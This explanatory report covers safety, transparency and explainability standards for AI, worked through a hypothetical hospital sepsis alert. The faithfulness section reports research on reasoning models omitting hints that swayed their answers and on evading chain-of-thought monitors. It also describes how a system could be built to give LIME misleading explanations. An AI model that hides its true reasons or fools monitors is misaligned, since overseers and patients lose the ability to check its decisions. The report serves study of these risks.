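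Restricting the conditions of use helps more. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. This makes past miles a better guide to future ones, although it also limits the data, as analysts point out. The provider of the sepsis alert could likewise prevent the alert from scoring patients outside its operational design domain, and could also restrict what it may do. An alert that can only call a nurse needs a much lower standard of proof than one that starts antibiotics by itself. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that where people fail fairly often, a moderately dependable surgical robot can still reduce the risk. These restrictions make the product less useful. They also require a way to detect when the system has left its permitted conditions, which is a safety function with its own failure rate.

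Simulation can speed up the trials by skipping the idle time between inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that handles one input a month could in theory be tested to the aviation standard in 16 days, at a tenth of a second per test. Flight controls handle ten inputs a second, so they have no idle time to skip. The tester also has to know the right answer for every input, and nobody could supply that for billions of simulated patients.

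A crash is easy to recognise when testing driving software. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that generates realistic traffic, including dangerous situations, and uses it to test the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. Over about 6,000 episodes, the car it controlled crashed about once every 240 miles, or some 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The simulator also gave the software the exact position of everything around the car, so the software might do worse on a real road.

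A simulator can expose a bad system quickly because bad systems fail often. To show that a system has only one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the simulator would have to include the rare events that cause such crashes, in the right proportions. Testers largely don't know those proportions, and checking them requires many miles of driving on real roads.

### What the standards for learning systems add

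IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, its counterpart for cars, mainly address malfunctions, in which a part breaks or a programmer makes a mistake. A learning system can do harm even when everything works as designed. For instance, a camera system may fail to recognise a pedestrian in a costume because nobody in the training images wore one.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this gap for road vehicles under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Under the standard, engineers look for conditions that can make a fault-free system behave dangerously, including low sun and predictable misuse by drivers. They classify driving situations by whether they are dangerous and whether they are known. They redesign the system to address known dangers, and search for unknown ones through simulation and road tests until they can argue that few remain. The rule of three limits that argument, because a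 search that finds nothing new supports only a claim about how rare any undiscovered dangers are.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the ideas of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the AI components of vehicles. Its main addition is safety engineering for data. Developers derive requirements for the dataset from the vehicle's hazards, check the data against those requirements and trace the model's errors back to possible causes, such as a type of road missing from the data. They then set out an argument that the component is safe enough. The document is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

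ISO/IEC TR 5469, from January 2024, covers functional safety and AI in any industry, including whether AI belongs in a safety function at all. It classifies systems by how the AI is used, from making decisions inside a safety function to having no possible influence on one. It also sorts AI technology into three classes: AI for which existing safety standards are enough, AI that needs additional methods that engineers can identify, and AI for which no known methods suffice. In the sepsis example, the watchdog could be ordinary code that IEC 61508 already covers, which is a good reason to keep the learned model out of the watchdog.

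TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a three-part successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which turns the guidance into requirements and adds examples.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires the developer to write a safety case, which is an assurance case whose top claim is about safety. The standard lists many topics, from unusual road users to maintenance, and the developer must address each or explain why it doesn't apply. The developer must also choose measurements that would show whether any claim in the case proves false once the product is in use. An independent assessor checks the case. UL 4600 sets no acceptable crash rate, so two companies could satisfy it with different ideas of what is safe enough.

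Waymo makes a similar division. It uses a safety framework and a safety case to decide whether to release a new version, and later checks them against its crash record. This order seems right, since a new version has no crash record until the company releases it.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from predictable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds. The provider chooses these itself, but must do so before testing, so it cannot set the pass mark after seeing the results.

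Article 15 adds requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, make the system resilient to errors and faults (the Act suggests backups), and protect it against attacks such as tampering with the training data. None of the documents in this group specifies how many missed sepsis cases a hospital may tolerate.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

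There is no agreed way to define a failure rate for a general-purpose model, such as a large language model. The definition must specify what counts as a trial, what counts as a failure and how the model is typically used. A trial could be one answer, one conversation or a week of work as an agent. Whether an answer is a failure depends on who asked, since a pharmacist may need to know how sepsis drugs can kill, but a poisoner could use the same explanation to harm someone. Typical use also changes as customers find new uses for the model.

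Developers can still calculate rates for narrow questions, but the scale of use makes those rates hard to interpret. If a developer runs 10,000 test conversations and finds no dangerous answers, the rule of three puts the rate for similar conversations below 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. If the model then has 100 million such conversations a day, that limit allows up to 30,000 dangerous answers daily. For the gravest harms, such as a model helping to start an epidemic, no society would accept the number of trials needed to measure a rate.

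The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is for developers of models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The chapter names four risks that every such developer must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

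For each of these risks, the developer defines tiers, mainly by what the model can do. A tier for biological weapons might begin where the model gives an untrained person substantial help in producing a pathogen. The developer tests the model, often with outside evaluators, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, which it may do in words instead of numbers. The developer must also explain in advance which levels of risk it will accept, leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, and hold back or restrict the model if the risk is too high. It sets this out in a framework and reports on each model to the Commission's AI Office.

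This is a hazard analysis in which the severity is fairly clear but the frequency is mostly a matter of judgement. Its advantage over a failure rate is that a developer can sometimes show that a model lacks a dangerous ability without knowing how often people will ask for it. However, each developer sets its own tiers, so one company could accept a model that another would reject.

The approach also gets weaker as models improve. Once a model has the dangerous ability, the developer has to rely on safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests. A filter's record with ordinary users is poor evidence of how well it will stop attackers, who will keep rewording a request until one version gets through.

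## Transparency standards and what they make public

Outsiders can judge a developer's risk tiers or a provider's pass mark only if they know what the company chose. Whether a disclosure is good enough depends on who receives it and what they need it for. A list of the hospitals that supplied the training records helps a buyer judge whether its own patients are similar, but it doesn't help a nurse decide whether to call a doctor.

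### Published models and secret ones

A provider that publishes all 50,000 weights of its sepsis alert lets anyone run it, but the numbers don't explain a patient's score. A rival sells an alert that consists of twelve rules, such as two points for a breathing rate above 22, and shows them only to an inspector from the regulator. The inspector can work out any patient's score on paper. So the published alert is largely unintelligible, while the secret one has an inspector who understands it well. (Whether the rules catch sepsis is another matter, and the inspector would need test results to find out.)

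Definitions of transparency differ over whether the recipient has to understand the information. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard that counted only information that is honest, bears on the causes of a decision and is in a form meaningful to the recipient. Giving a nurse a model's 50,000 weights would not meet that definition. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) uses a looser one, which requires that stakeholders receive relevant information about the system. The looser definition seems more practical for an assessor, because when a nurse can't use a disclosure, it helps the assessor tell whether the provider withheld something or explained it badly.

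### Five audiences in IEEE 7001

The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published its transparency standard, IEEE 7001-2021, in March 2022. Its scope includes software that recommends medical diagnoses, and anyone can read it for free (IEEE, 2022). The standard has separate scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5. Winfield and colleagues, who helped write the standard, give some of the levels from the 2021 draft in a version shortened for robots, so the wording in the published standard may differ.

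Level 1 for users requires a manual that "sets out how a robot will behave in different circumstances". Level 2 requires an interactive simulation. Level 3 requires the robot to explain its last action, and level 4 requires it to answer "what would you do if" questions. The draft left level 5 undefined. An assessor only has to decide whether the required feature is demonstrably present.

A matching level 1 entry for the sepsis alert could be: "The provider supplies a manual that explains what the alert does when a score passes the threshold, when the latest blood result is more than a day old, when no readings have arrived for half an hour, and when the patient is under 18." An assessor can check the manual for each of these four cases. The draft's wording is easier to satisfy because it does not specify which circumstances the manual must cover.

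Entries for the other audiences might look like this:

| Audience | Level in the 2021 draft | Entry for the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 1: the system identifies itself as an autonomous system | A notice by each bed tells patients and visitors that a program scores the patient's readings |
| Safety certifiers | 2: the maker describes the system and how it was validated | The assessor receives the specification, the definition of a sepsis case and the results of the silent trial |
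| Accident investigators | 2: the system keeps a time-stamped log | The hospital can retrieve the readings, scores and alerts for any patient |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2: the maker has carried out an ethical risk assessment | The provider hands over its written assessment of whom missed cases and false alarms could harm |

A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for only one audience, so the provider of the sepsis alert could claim compliance based on its manual alone. Winfield and colleagues call a claim of compliance misleading if it doesn't give the levels. They want assessors to report the level for each of the five audiences, and a buyer should ask for all five. The levels a product needs depend on the harm it could do, and the draft doesn't set them. Winfield and colleagues suggest that designers also record why they consider higher levels unnecessary, which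 could be as useful to a critic as the levels.

### Lists of what to disclose

IEEE 7001 covers what information each audience should get. ISO/IEC 12792, published in November 2025, names the items a company might disclose and groups them under the system's context, the system itself, its models and its datasets. The context includes labour practices and environmental effects. The items for the system include functional limitations, uses the provider rules out and a comparison with alternative systems. For the sepsis alert, the alternative might be the checklist nurses already use.

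The standard is a taxonomy to help organisations identify what information their audiences need, so a company can follow its vocabulary and still disclose little. It is also a European standard, but that alone does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. ISO charges 181 Swiss francs for the text.

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), the first of NIST's "zero drafts", is more concrete. It provides one template with seven main fields for datasets and another with eight for models. The fields for models cover identity, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. Only identity is compulsory in the basic template, and governance is recommended. A provider could therefore conform to the basic template with a document that identifies the model but contains no test results. A default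 profile adds requirements and recommendations, but organisations may change or replace it.

The draft covers models and datasets but not complete systems, because NIST considers the practice of documenting systems less mature. This is a serious gap for the sepsis alert, because the share of cases it catches depends on the threshold, which the hospital sets outside the model, and on the code that fetches the readings. The draft also leaves out a language model's filters. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, asked for clearer guidance on systems when it commented on an earlier outline, as CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports.

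### What the AI Act requires

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply concise, complete, correct and clear instructions that the deployer can understand. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, known circumstances that could reduce accuracy or create risks, the arrangements for human oversight and the maintenance the system needs. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people. The hospital would be entitled to learn that the provider had tested the alert only on adults, but not to see the model's weights.

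Even after August 2028, these rules may not apply in full to medical devices. The 2026 amendment lets the Commission limit the AI Act's requirements where the law on a type of product already contains similar ones, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 and mostly concerns people who encounter an AI system or its output. Providers must design systems that interact with people, such as chatbots, so that people know they are dealing with AI. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marking (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, and must label deepfakes and some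 published texts on matters of public interest. All four duties have exceptions.

None of this clearly entitles a patient to be told about the sepsis alert. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude decision-support systems from the first duty if the user only sees the output and can't interact with the system. Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, but only for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring. Other laws, such as those on data protection, may still require someone to tell the patient.

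Two details could change that answer. The Act lists emergency triage of patients, so an alert in an emergency department might qualify. According to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission offers draft guidance on risk classification* (2026), the draft guidance also treats systems that infer a patient's health from signals such as an ECG as biometric categorisation. If the final version extends this to heart rate and breathing rate, the hospital might have to notify every patient on the ward under Article 50. A chatbot that answered patients' questions about their scores would need a notice either way, but one used only by trained health professionals might not, because, according to RAPS's *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under AI Act*, they can be expected to know that it is an AI system.

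### Checking a disclosure

An assessor can verify a claim of transparency by checking whether the disclosure is present, complete and true. Checking that the provider of the sepsis alert has supplied instructions is quick. The assessor can then check their completeness against a list of what they should contain, which Article 13 or one of the templates can provide. To check whether the instructions are true, the assessor needs the evidence behind them, and might rerun the provider's test or trace a sample of training records back to the hospitals named.

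Epic calculated the AUC of its first sepsis model correctly, but buyers also needed to know how the company had defined a case of sepsis. An assessor should therefore insist on seeing that definition alongside any accuracy figure.

Validation tests whether the intended audience can use the disclosure to make a decision. The provider could give the instructions to 20 people who choose software for hospitals, and only a sales brochure to another 20. Each person then decides whether the alert is suitable for the children's ward, and what staff should do if the laboratory's computer fails. If the two groups do equally well, the instructions didn't help, however complete they are. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend user testing and even designing documents with their readers, but only as far as the organisation's objectives call for it.

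### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure transparency. It scored 13 companies that make foundation models, large models on which many products depend. The 100 indicators cover the resources that went into a company's main model, the model itself, and its distribution and effects. For example, one indicator is whether a company discloses the five largest public sources of its training data. Each indicator comes with notes on what would satisfy it. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the information on the other six.

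| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM came first in 2025 with 95 points, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. They published many test results, but no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. Without that information, a buyer can't tell how much of a model's benchmark score comes from having trained on the test questions.

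The averages are not directly comparable. In 2023 the researchers relied on information that was already public, while in 2024 the companies could publish new information in their reports, which explains much of that year's rise. For 2025 the researchers replaced many indicators, made several stricter and added new participants. The new participants can't explain the whole fall, because the scores of returning companies also fell, Meta's by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, but the stricter indicators might explain much of it. Some companies stopped publishing information they had published before, which is the firmest evidence of a decline. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

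The index also shows that a company can release a model's weights without being transparent about the model. Among companies that release weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

A high score doesn't mean that a model is safe or that anyone has used the disclosures. A high score also partly reflects effort, since companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. The scores are for models from around early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and no 2026 edition appears to have come out.

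### Objections, and access in tiers

Companies object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. The objection is fair for the exact mix of training data, which a rival could copy, but much weaker for error rates, since a rival gains little from knowing that an alert misses 20% of cases. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. However, IBM sells mainly to other companies, and in the index companies that do so were consistently more open than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because business customers ask more questions.

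Security is a better reason for secrecy in some systems than in others. An attacker who knew exactly how a language model's filter worked could word requests to get past it, whereas few people would have reason to trick a sepsis alert. For the alert, privacy is a stronger reason for secrecy than security. If the provider publishes that its training data included one patient over 100 from a small town, neighbours may be able to identify the patient. Amironesei and Dunietz add that even compiling such details inside a company can let staff identify people without permission.

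A disclosure document can be useful even if few people read it. One hospital statistician who spots a bad definition of sepsis can warn other hospitals. Amironesei and Dunietz point out that staff also tend to behave differently if they expect outsiders to see their decisions. A notice to patients does need to be read, because it can't inform the choices of a patient who hasn't read it. Disclosure can also do harm. Long documents can overwhelm people, and a disclosure can reassure them when it shouldn't. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which tools for explaining a model made people overconfident in it.

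Tiered access addresses many of these objections by giving different readers different amounts of detail. For the sepsis alert, patients could get a few plain sentences and a person to contact. The public could look up the intended use, the test results and the definition of a case. The hospital would receive the full instructions, and an assessor could examine the weights, the source code and a sample of training records under a duty of confidentiality. Amironesei and Dunietz allow for tiers but prefer whichever arrangement requires the fewest steps and approvals of readers, as far as the organisation's objectives permit.

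Tiered disclosure requires people in the outer tiers to trust those further in. If the provider picks the assessor and can veto the report, a confidential inspection gives the public almost no information. The assessor should at least be free to publish the verdict, what it covered and what the provider refused to show. Customers should also be free to publish what they find. If a contract had banned the University of Michigan from publishing its test of Epic's alert, other hospitals would not have learned the results.

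## Comprehensibility standards and how understanding is tested

Even a complete disclosure can't show whether a nurse understands a sepsis alert. That depends on the nurse as well as the alert, so understanding has to be tested with people.

Comprehensibility differs from interpretability and explanation, though the three are easily confused. Interpretability is a property of the model. For example, an alert that adds up points for abnormal readings is interpretable. An explanation is information given to a person, such as a line under the score that reads "mainly fast breathing and high lactate". Either may help a nurse understand the alert, but neither guarantees it. A nurse with no time to add up the points gains little from being able to see how they are assigned, and a nurse who has worked with an opaque alert for two years may predict it quite well without any explanation.

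### ISO/IEC TS 6254 and NIST's four principles

Under TS 6254, a technical specification from September 2025, an AI system is explainable if a particular group of people can understand why it behaves as it does (ISO/IEC, 2025). An alert can therefore be explainable to one audience but not to another. A model has intrinsic interpretability if its decision process is stored in an intelligible form. Access to a model's parameters isn't enough, because ISO/IEC note that millions of them usually aren't intelligible. They also define simulatability as people's ability to work out the output in their heads from the information they have.

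TS 6254 describes methods that organisations can use, so a provider could follow it without showing that any nurse had understood anything. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), proposes principles for systems that are meant or required to be explainable.

| Principle | What the system should do | How the sepsis alert could fail |
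|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Supply evidence or reasons for its output or process | It shows a score of 0.7 and nothing else |
| Meaningful | Give explanations that the intended audience understands | It shows the nurse a page of coefficients |
| Explanation accuracy | Correctly reflect how it produced the output | It blames fast breathing for a score that came from something else |
| Knowledge limits | Operate only in the conditions it was designed for, and when confident enough | It scores a ten-year-old after training on adults |

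The first principle sets no standard of quality, so a false and unreadable explanation would satisfy it. The second and third can conflict, because a short explanation is easier to understand but leaves out more of what the model did. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and allow different levels of detail. They found little research on how to test knowledge limits, although part of this is easy for the alert, since a few lines of ordinary code can prevent it from scoring a child.

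Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closer to requiring comprehension. Providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them understand the systems' capacities and limits and interpret their output correctly. The article doesn't specify how to check whether those people can do this.

### Experiments with people

People who understand a system should be able to predict its output, notice when it is wrong, say what would change the result, and make better decisions with an explanation than without one. Researchers have measured all of these abilities, and people who have one don't always have the others.

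Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, took their method from school reading tests. They defined the comprehensibility of a program as the average accuracy with which people can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly. In one experiment, they gave 43 students with a background in logic programming an invented chemistry problem. Twenty-two students first tried to work out the hidden rule from examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 then averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After reading four short rules that a machine learning program had found, they averaged 5.24.

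Some of that improvement could have come from practice, because these students took a similar test twice. But the 21 students who saw the rules straight away averaged 4.33, so most of the improvement probably came from the rules. However, most nurses have no training in logic programming, and a neural network doesn't contain four such rules for them to read.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people make decisions. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but the researchers varied whether the model used two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and whether its formula was visible or hidden.

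In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people given the eight-feature model with its formula hidden, even though copying their model's predictions would have improved their own, on average, for ordinary apartments.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new people and lower prices, gave the same result.

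Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the odd layout because the formula gave them too much to look at. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out unusual apartments, and for them the difference essentially disappeared. People with a visible formula also corrected mistakes better in the third experiment, where everyone had to write down their own estimates before seeing the model. The evidence about mistakes comes mainly from one invented apartment, and the participants were online workers, not professionals. Even so, a hospital shouldn't assume that nurses who can see an alert's rules will notice when the rules go wrong.

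### Results from 2025 and 2026

Muggleton and Schmid later joined a study in which language models wrote the explanations. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, taught people to choose the most informative test for finding a fault in an electrical circuit, then gave them similar problems with water pipes and ordered lists. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned only from practice with feedback, 62 also read the language models' explanations, and 42 read short ones by experts. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups on any of the three tasks. Yet when they used language models to grade explanations, the models rated the machine-written ones above the hand-written templates from earlier experiments, which had helped people learn.

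People who had done well on their first question seemed to benefit from the experts' short explanations of circuits. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis of 56 people split across three groups, so it needs to be replicated. But it fits the researchers' view that an explanation can do harm if following it takes more effort than solving the problem.

Language models can also explain their own answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people a model's answer to a yes/no question and asked how the model would answer a changed version, for example whether some birds fly instead of whether all do. People predicted more accurately when they could read the model's explanation. Other language models given the same task also improved, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker predictor and 15 for a stronger one. The explanations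 came from older models, such as GPT-4.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from two newer Qwen models did not help five other models predict the Qwen models' unusual behaviour and mistakes, where explanations are probably needed most. After the Qwen models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were confident and specific about what would change the answer, but often wrong.

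Researchers use language models as predictors because studies with people are slow and expensive. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a model may predict well without using the explanation at all, and Ai and colleagues' graders liked explanations that taught people nothing extra. A hospital will therefore have to ask its nurses to find out whether they understand an alert.

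### A comprehension test for the sepsis alert

The hospital could recruit 80 ward nurses and randomly assign them to two groups of 40. One group sees only the alert's score, while the other also sees an explanation listing the three readings that raised the score most. After ten minutes of training, every nurse works through 48 short cases from old records, 12 for each task.

| Ability | Task | Standard, set in advance |
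|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | Read 12 charts and say whether the alert will sound for each patient | At least 80% correct |
| Spot an error | Review 12 scores, 4 of them wrong for a reason visible in the chart, and mark the ones to distrust | On average, at least 3 of the 4 wrong scores marked, and no more than 1 of the 8 sound ones |
| Say what would change the result | For 12 patients with an alert, say whether it would still have sounded if one named reading had been normal | At least 80% correct |
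| Decide better | For 12 patients, choose between calling a doctor, repeating the measurements and doing nothing new | More correct decisions than the group without the explanation |

In the first task, the alert should sound for half of the patients. It is mostly silent on an ordinary ward, so with a typical mix of patients, a nurse who always answered "no alert" would get a high mark without understanding it. The second task includes correct scores as well as wrong ones, because a nurse who distrusts every score will catch every error. One of the wrong scores might come from a breathing rate of 16 typed as 61.

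An engineer can get the correct answers for the third task by changing the reading and rerunning the alert. For the fourth, a panel of doctors who know what happened to each patient must agree on the right decision before the test begins.

Comparing the groups shows whether the explanation made the difference. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the same predictor instead answers first without the explanation and then with it. This design needs fewer nurses, but some would do better the second time because they had thought about the case longer. If individual marks typically vary by about 15 percentage points, two groups of 40 give a margin of error of about 7 points on the difference between their average marks. The test could detect a 10-point improvement but would probably miss one of 3 points.

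The hospital might find that the explanation helps nurses predict the alert but makes them miss more errors, as the visible formula did with apartments. It should then drop the explanation or add a warning about unusual readings, because an overlooked error can harm a patient. It could also test a different kind of explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports that, in research on language models, step-by-step reasons helped predictors much more than lists of important inputs. Passing the test would show only what nurses can do in a quiet room, so the hospital would still need monitoring to measure how they use the alert on a busy ward.

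### Whether the explanation is faithful

An explanation can help a nurse predict the alert and still give the wrong reason for it. Suppose the alert depends mainly on a doctor's order for blood cultures, but the screen gives fast breathing as the reason. Many patients with suspected sepsis have both, so the nurse's predictions will usually be correct. The explanation is unfaithful because it doesn't reflect what the model did.

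In TS 6254, ISO/IEC count both rationales and justifications as explanations. A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision, while a justification gives grounds that would be enough to reach the decision but may have played no part in it. ISO/IEC also accept that an explanation for end users may put ease of understanding ahead of faithfulness. That seems reasonable if the explanation only leaves out detail, but not if it gives a false reason.

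Phillips and colleagues describe tests that remove the inputs listed as important in an explanation and measure how much the output changes. If the screen shows fast breathing as the reason for a score of 0.7, an engineer can enter a normal breathing rate and run the alert again. A fall to 0.4 would support the explanation, while a fall to only 0.68 would count against it, though not conclusively, because the heart rate may carry much of the same information.

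Many explanations come from a separate program that has access only to the model's inputs and outputs. One such tool, LIME, makes small changes to a case, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results. Phillips and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who showed how a developer could make LIME produce misleading explanations. The altered cases differ slightly from real ones, so the developer can build a system that treats the two differently. For example, an alert could use insurance status to score real patients but ignore it when scoring LIME's altered cases.

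Reasoning models, which are language models that write out their thinking before they answer, seem to offer a more direct explanation, but the written reasoning can omit what influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested the faithfulness of this reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. When a hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

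Later work suggests this depends on the task. A model can use a simple hint without writing out any reasoning. Later in 2025, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that models find it much harder to hide what they are doing when a task is too difficult to do without writing out the steps. Training models to explain themselves is not yet a reliable solution, since the trained models in *Would this change your answer?* also did poorly on a test with hints. The 2025 percentages come from older models and shouldn't be applied to current ones. A hospital should still be careful with simple tasks, such as deciding whether a nurse's note mentions an infection, because a model may not need written reasoning to do them.

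### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

A hospital could avoid unfaithful explanations by buying a model that doesn't need a separate one. The American computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). The core of the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a decision can seriously harm someone, people need to be able to check the reasoning behind it.
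2. A separate explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the model completely, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original.
3. Where the data consist of meaningful features, such as blood results, a carefully built interpretable model usually predicts about as well as an opaque one.
4. People should therefore not use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs as well.

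The experiment with apartments weakens the first premise a little, since people who can see a model's reasoning don't necessarily check it. But an assessor who has a week has a better chance of checking it properly than a nurse who has a minute. If an alert's rules added four points when a doctor ordered blood cultures, the assessor could see that the alert had partly learned to detect doctors' suspicions, much as Epic's first model did.

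The second premise holds for explanations meant to imitate the whole model, but a partial explanation can still be exactly true. For example, "The alert would not have sounded if the breathing rate had been 16" describes only one patient, and an engineer can check it in seconds.

The argument depends most on its third premise. In Rudin's best-known example, a few short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial tool that American courts use. Rudin also argues more generally that if many different models fit the data almost equally well, some of them are likely to be simple. The case is weaker for images and free text, where single pixels and words mean little by themselves. A hospital can test the premise for sepsis by running both kinds of model on its own records.

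The philosopher Alex John London replied in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine often relies on treatments nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. On this view, careful evidence that a system works matters more than an explanation of how it works. Phillips and colleagues add that people's explanations of their own decisions are largely unreliable, so hospitals already depend on judgements that nobody can faithfully explain.

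London's reply is strong when the evidence comes from a good trial in similar conditions, but much weaker when the provider has only tested the alert on old records from other hospitals. In that case, an interpretable model at least lets experts look for reasons it might fail in a new place. Rudin's conclusion applies only where an interpretable model performs as well, so the two positions conflict less than they appear to. If an opaque alert caught 90% of cases and an interpretable one 80%, with the same number of false alarms, the opaque one would flag 100 more of every 1,000 sepsis patients, and the hospital should probably choose it. If the figures were 81% and 80%, the interpretable alert would be the better choice.

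### The right to an explanation

Patients may want an explanation so they can challenge a decision. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of a high-risk system about the system's part in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

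The right covers only the high-risk uses that the Act lists, except critical infrastructure, and only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The sepsis alert is not a listed use on an ordinary ward, so patients there would have no claim under Article 86, but it might count as a listed use in emergency triage. The rules for listed uses don't apply until December 2027, so the right will probably have little practical effect before then.

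Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check had rated the customer a poor risk.

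The Court held that the customer could demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

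The ruling therefore requires an explanation to be both faithful and understandable, and the third task in the nurses' test measures the information it suggests. A patient might not be able to use the ruling against the hospital, because the GDPR right mainly concerns decisions made solely by automated means, and a nurse and a doctor make the decisions when the sepsis alert is used. But in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the Court held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if someone else draws strongly on it. The hospital's defence would be weaker if its staff followed the alert almost automatically.

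## Accountability standards and the records they require

A patient's family could get a faithful, readable explanation of why the sepsis alert did not go off and still not know who has to answer for it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens uses "actor" for the party that owes an explanation and "forum" for the party that receives it. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. A hospital's forum might be a court, a regulator or its own board.

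Accountability requires a provider to explain a failure, answer questions about it, and face consequences if its answers are judged inadequate. A provider that sends an affected family a ten-page account of the failure but takes no questions has only given its own version of events. If a regulator questions the provider and condemns its answers but can't impose consequences, the provider can ignore the judgment.

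Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in an organisation. Companies that call themselves accountable usually mean the virtue, which is hard to test. An assessor can test the mechanism by asking which forum the company answers to, what that forum may demand to see and what it can do if it dislikes the answer.

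### Responsibility, liability and traceability

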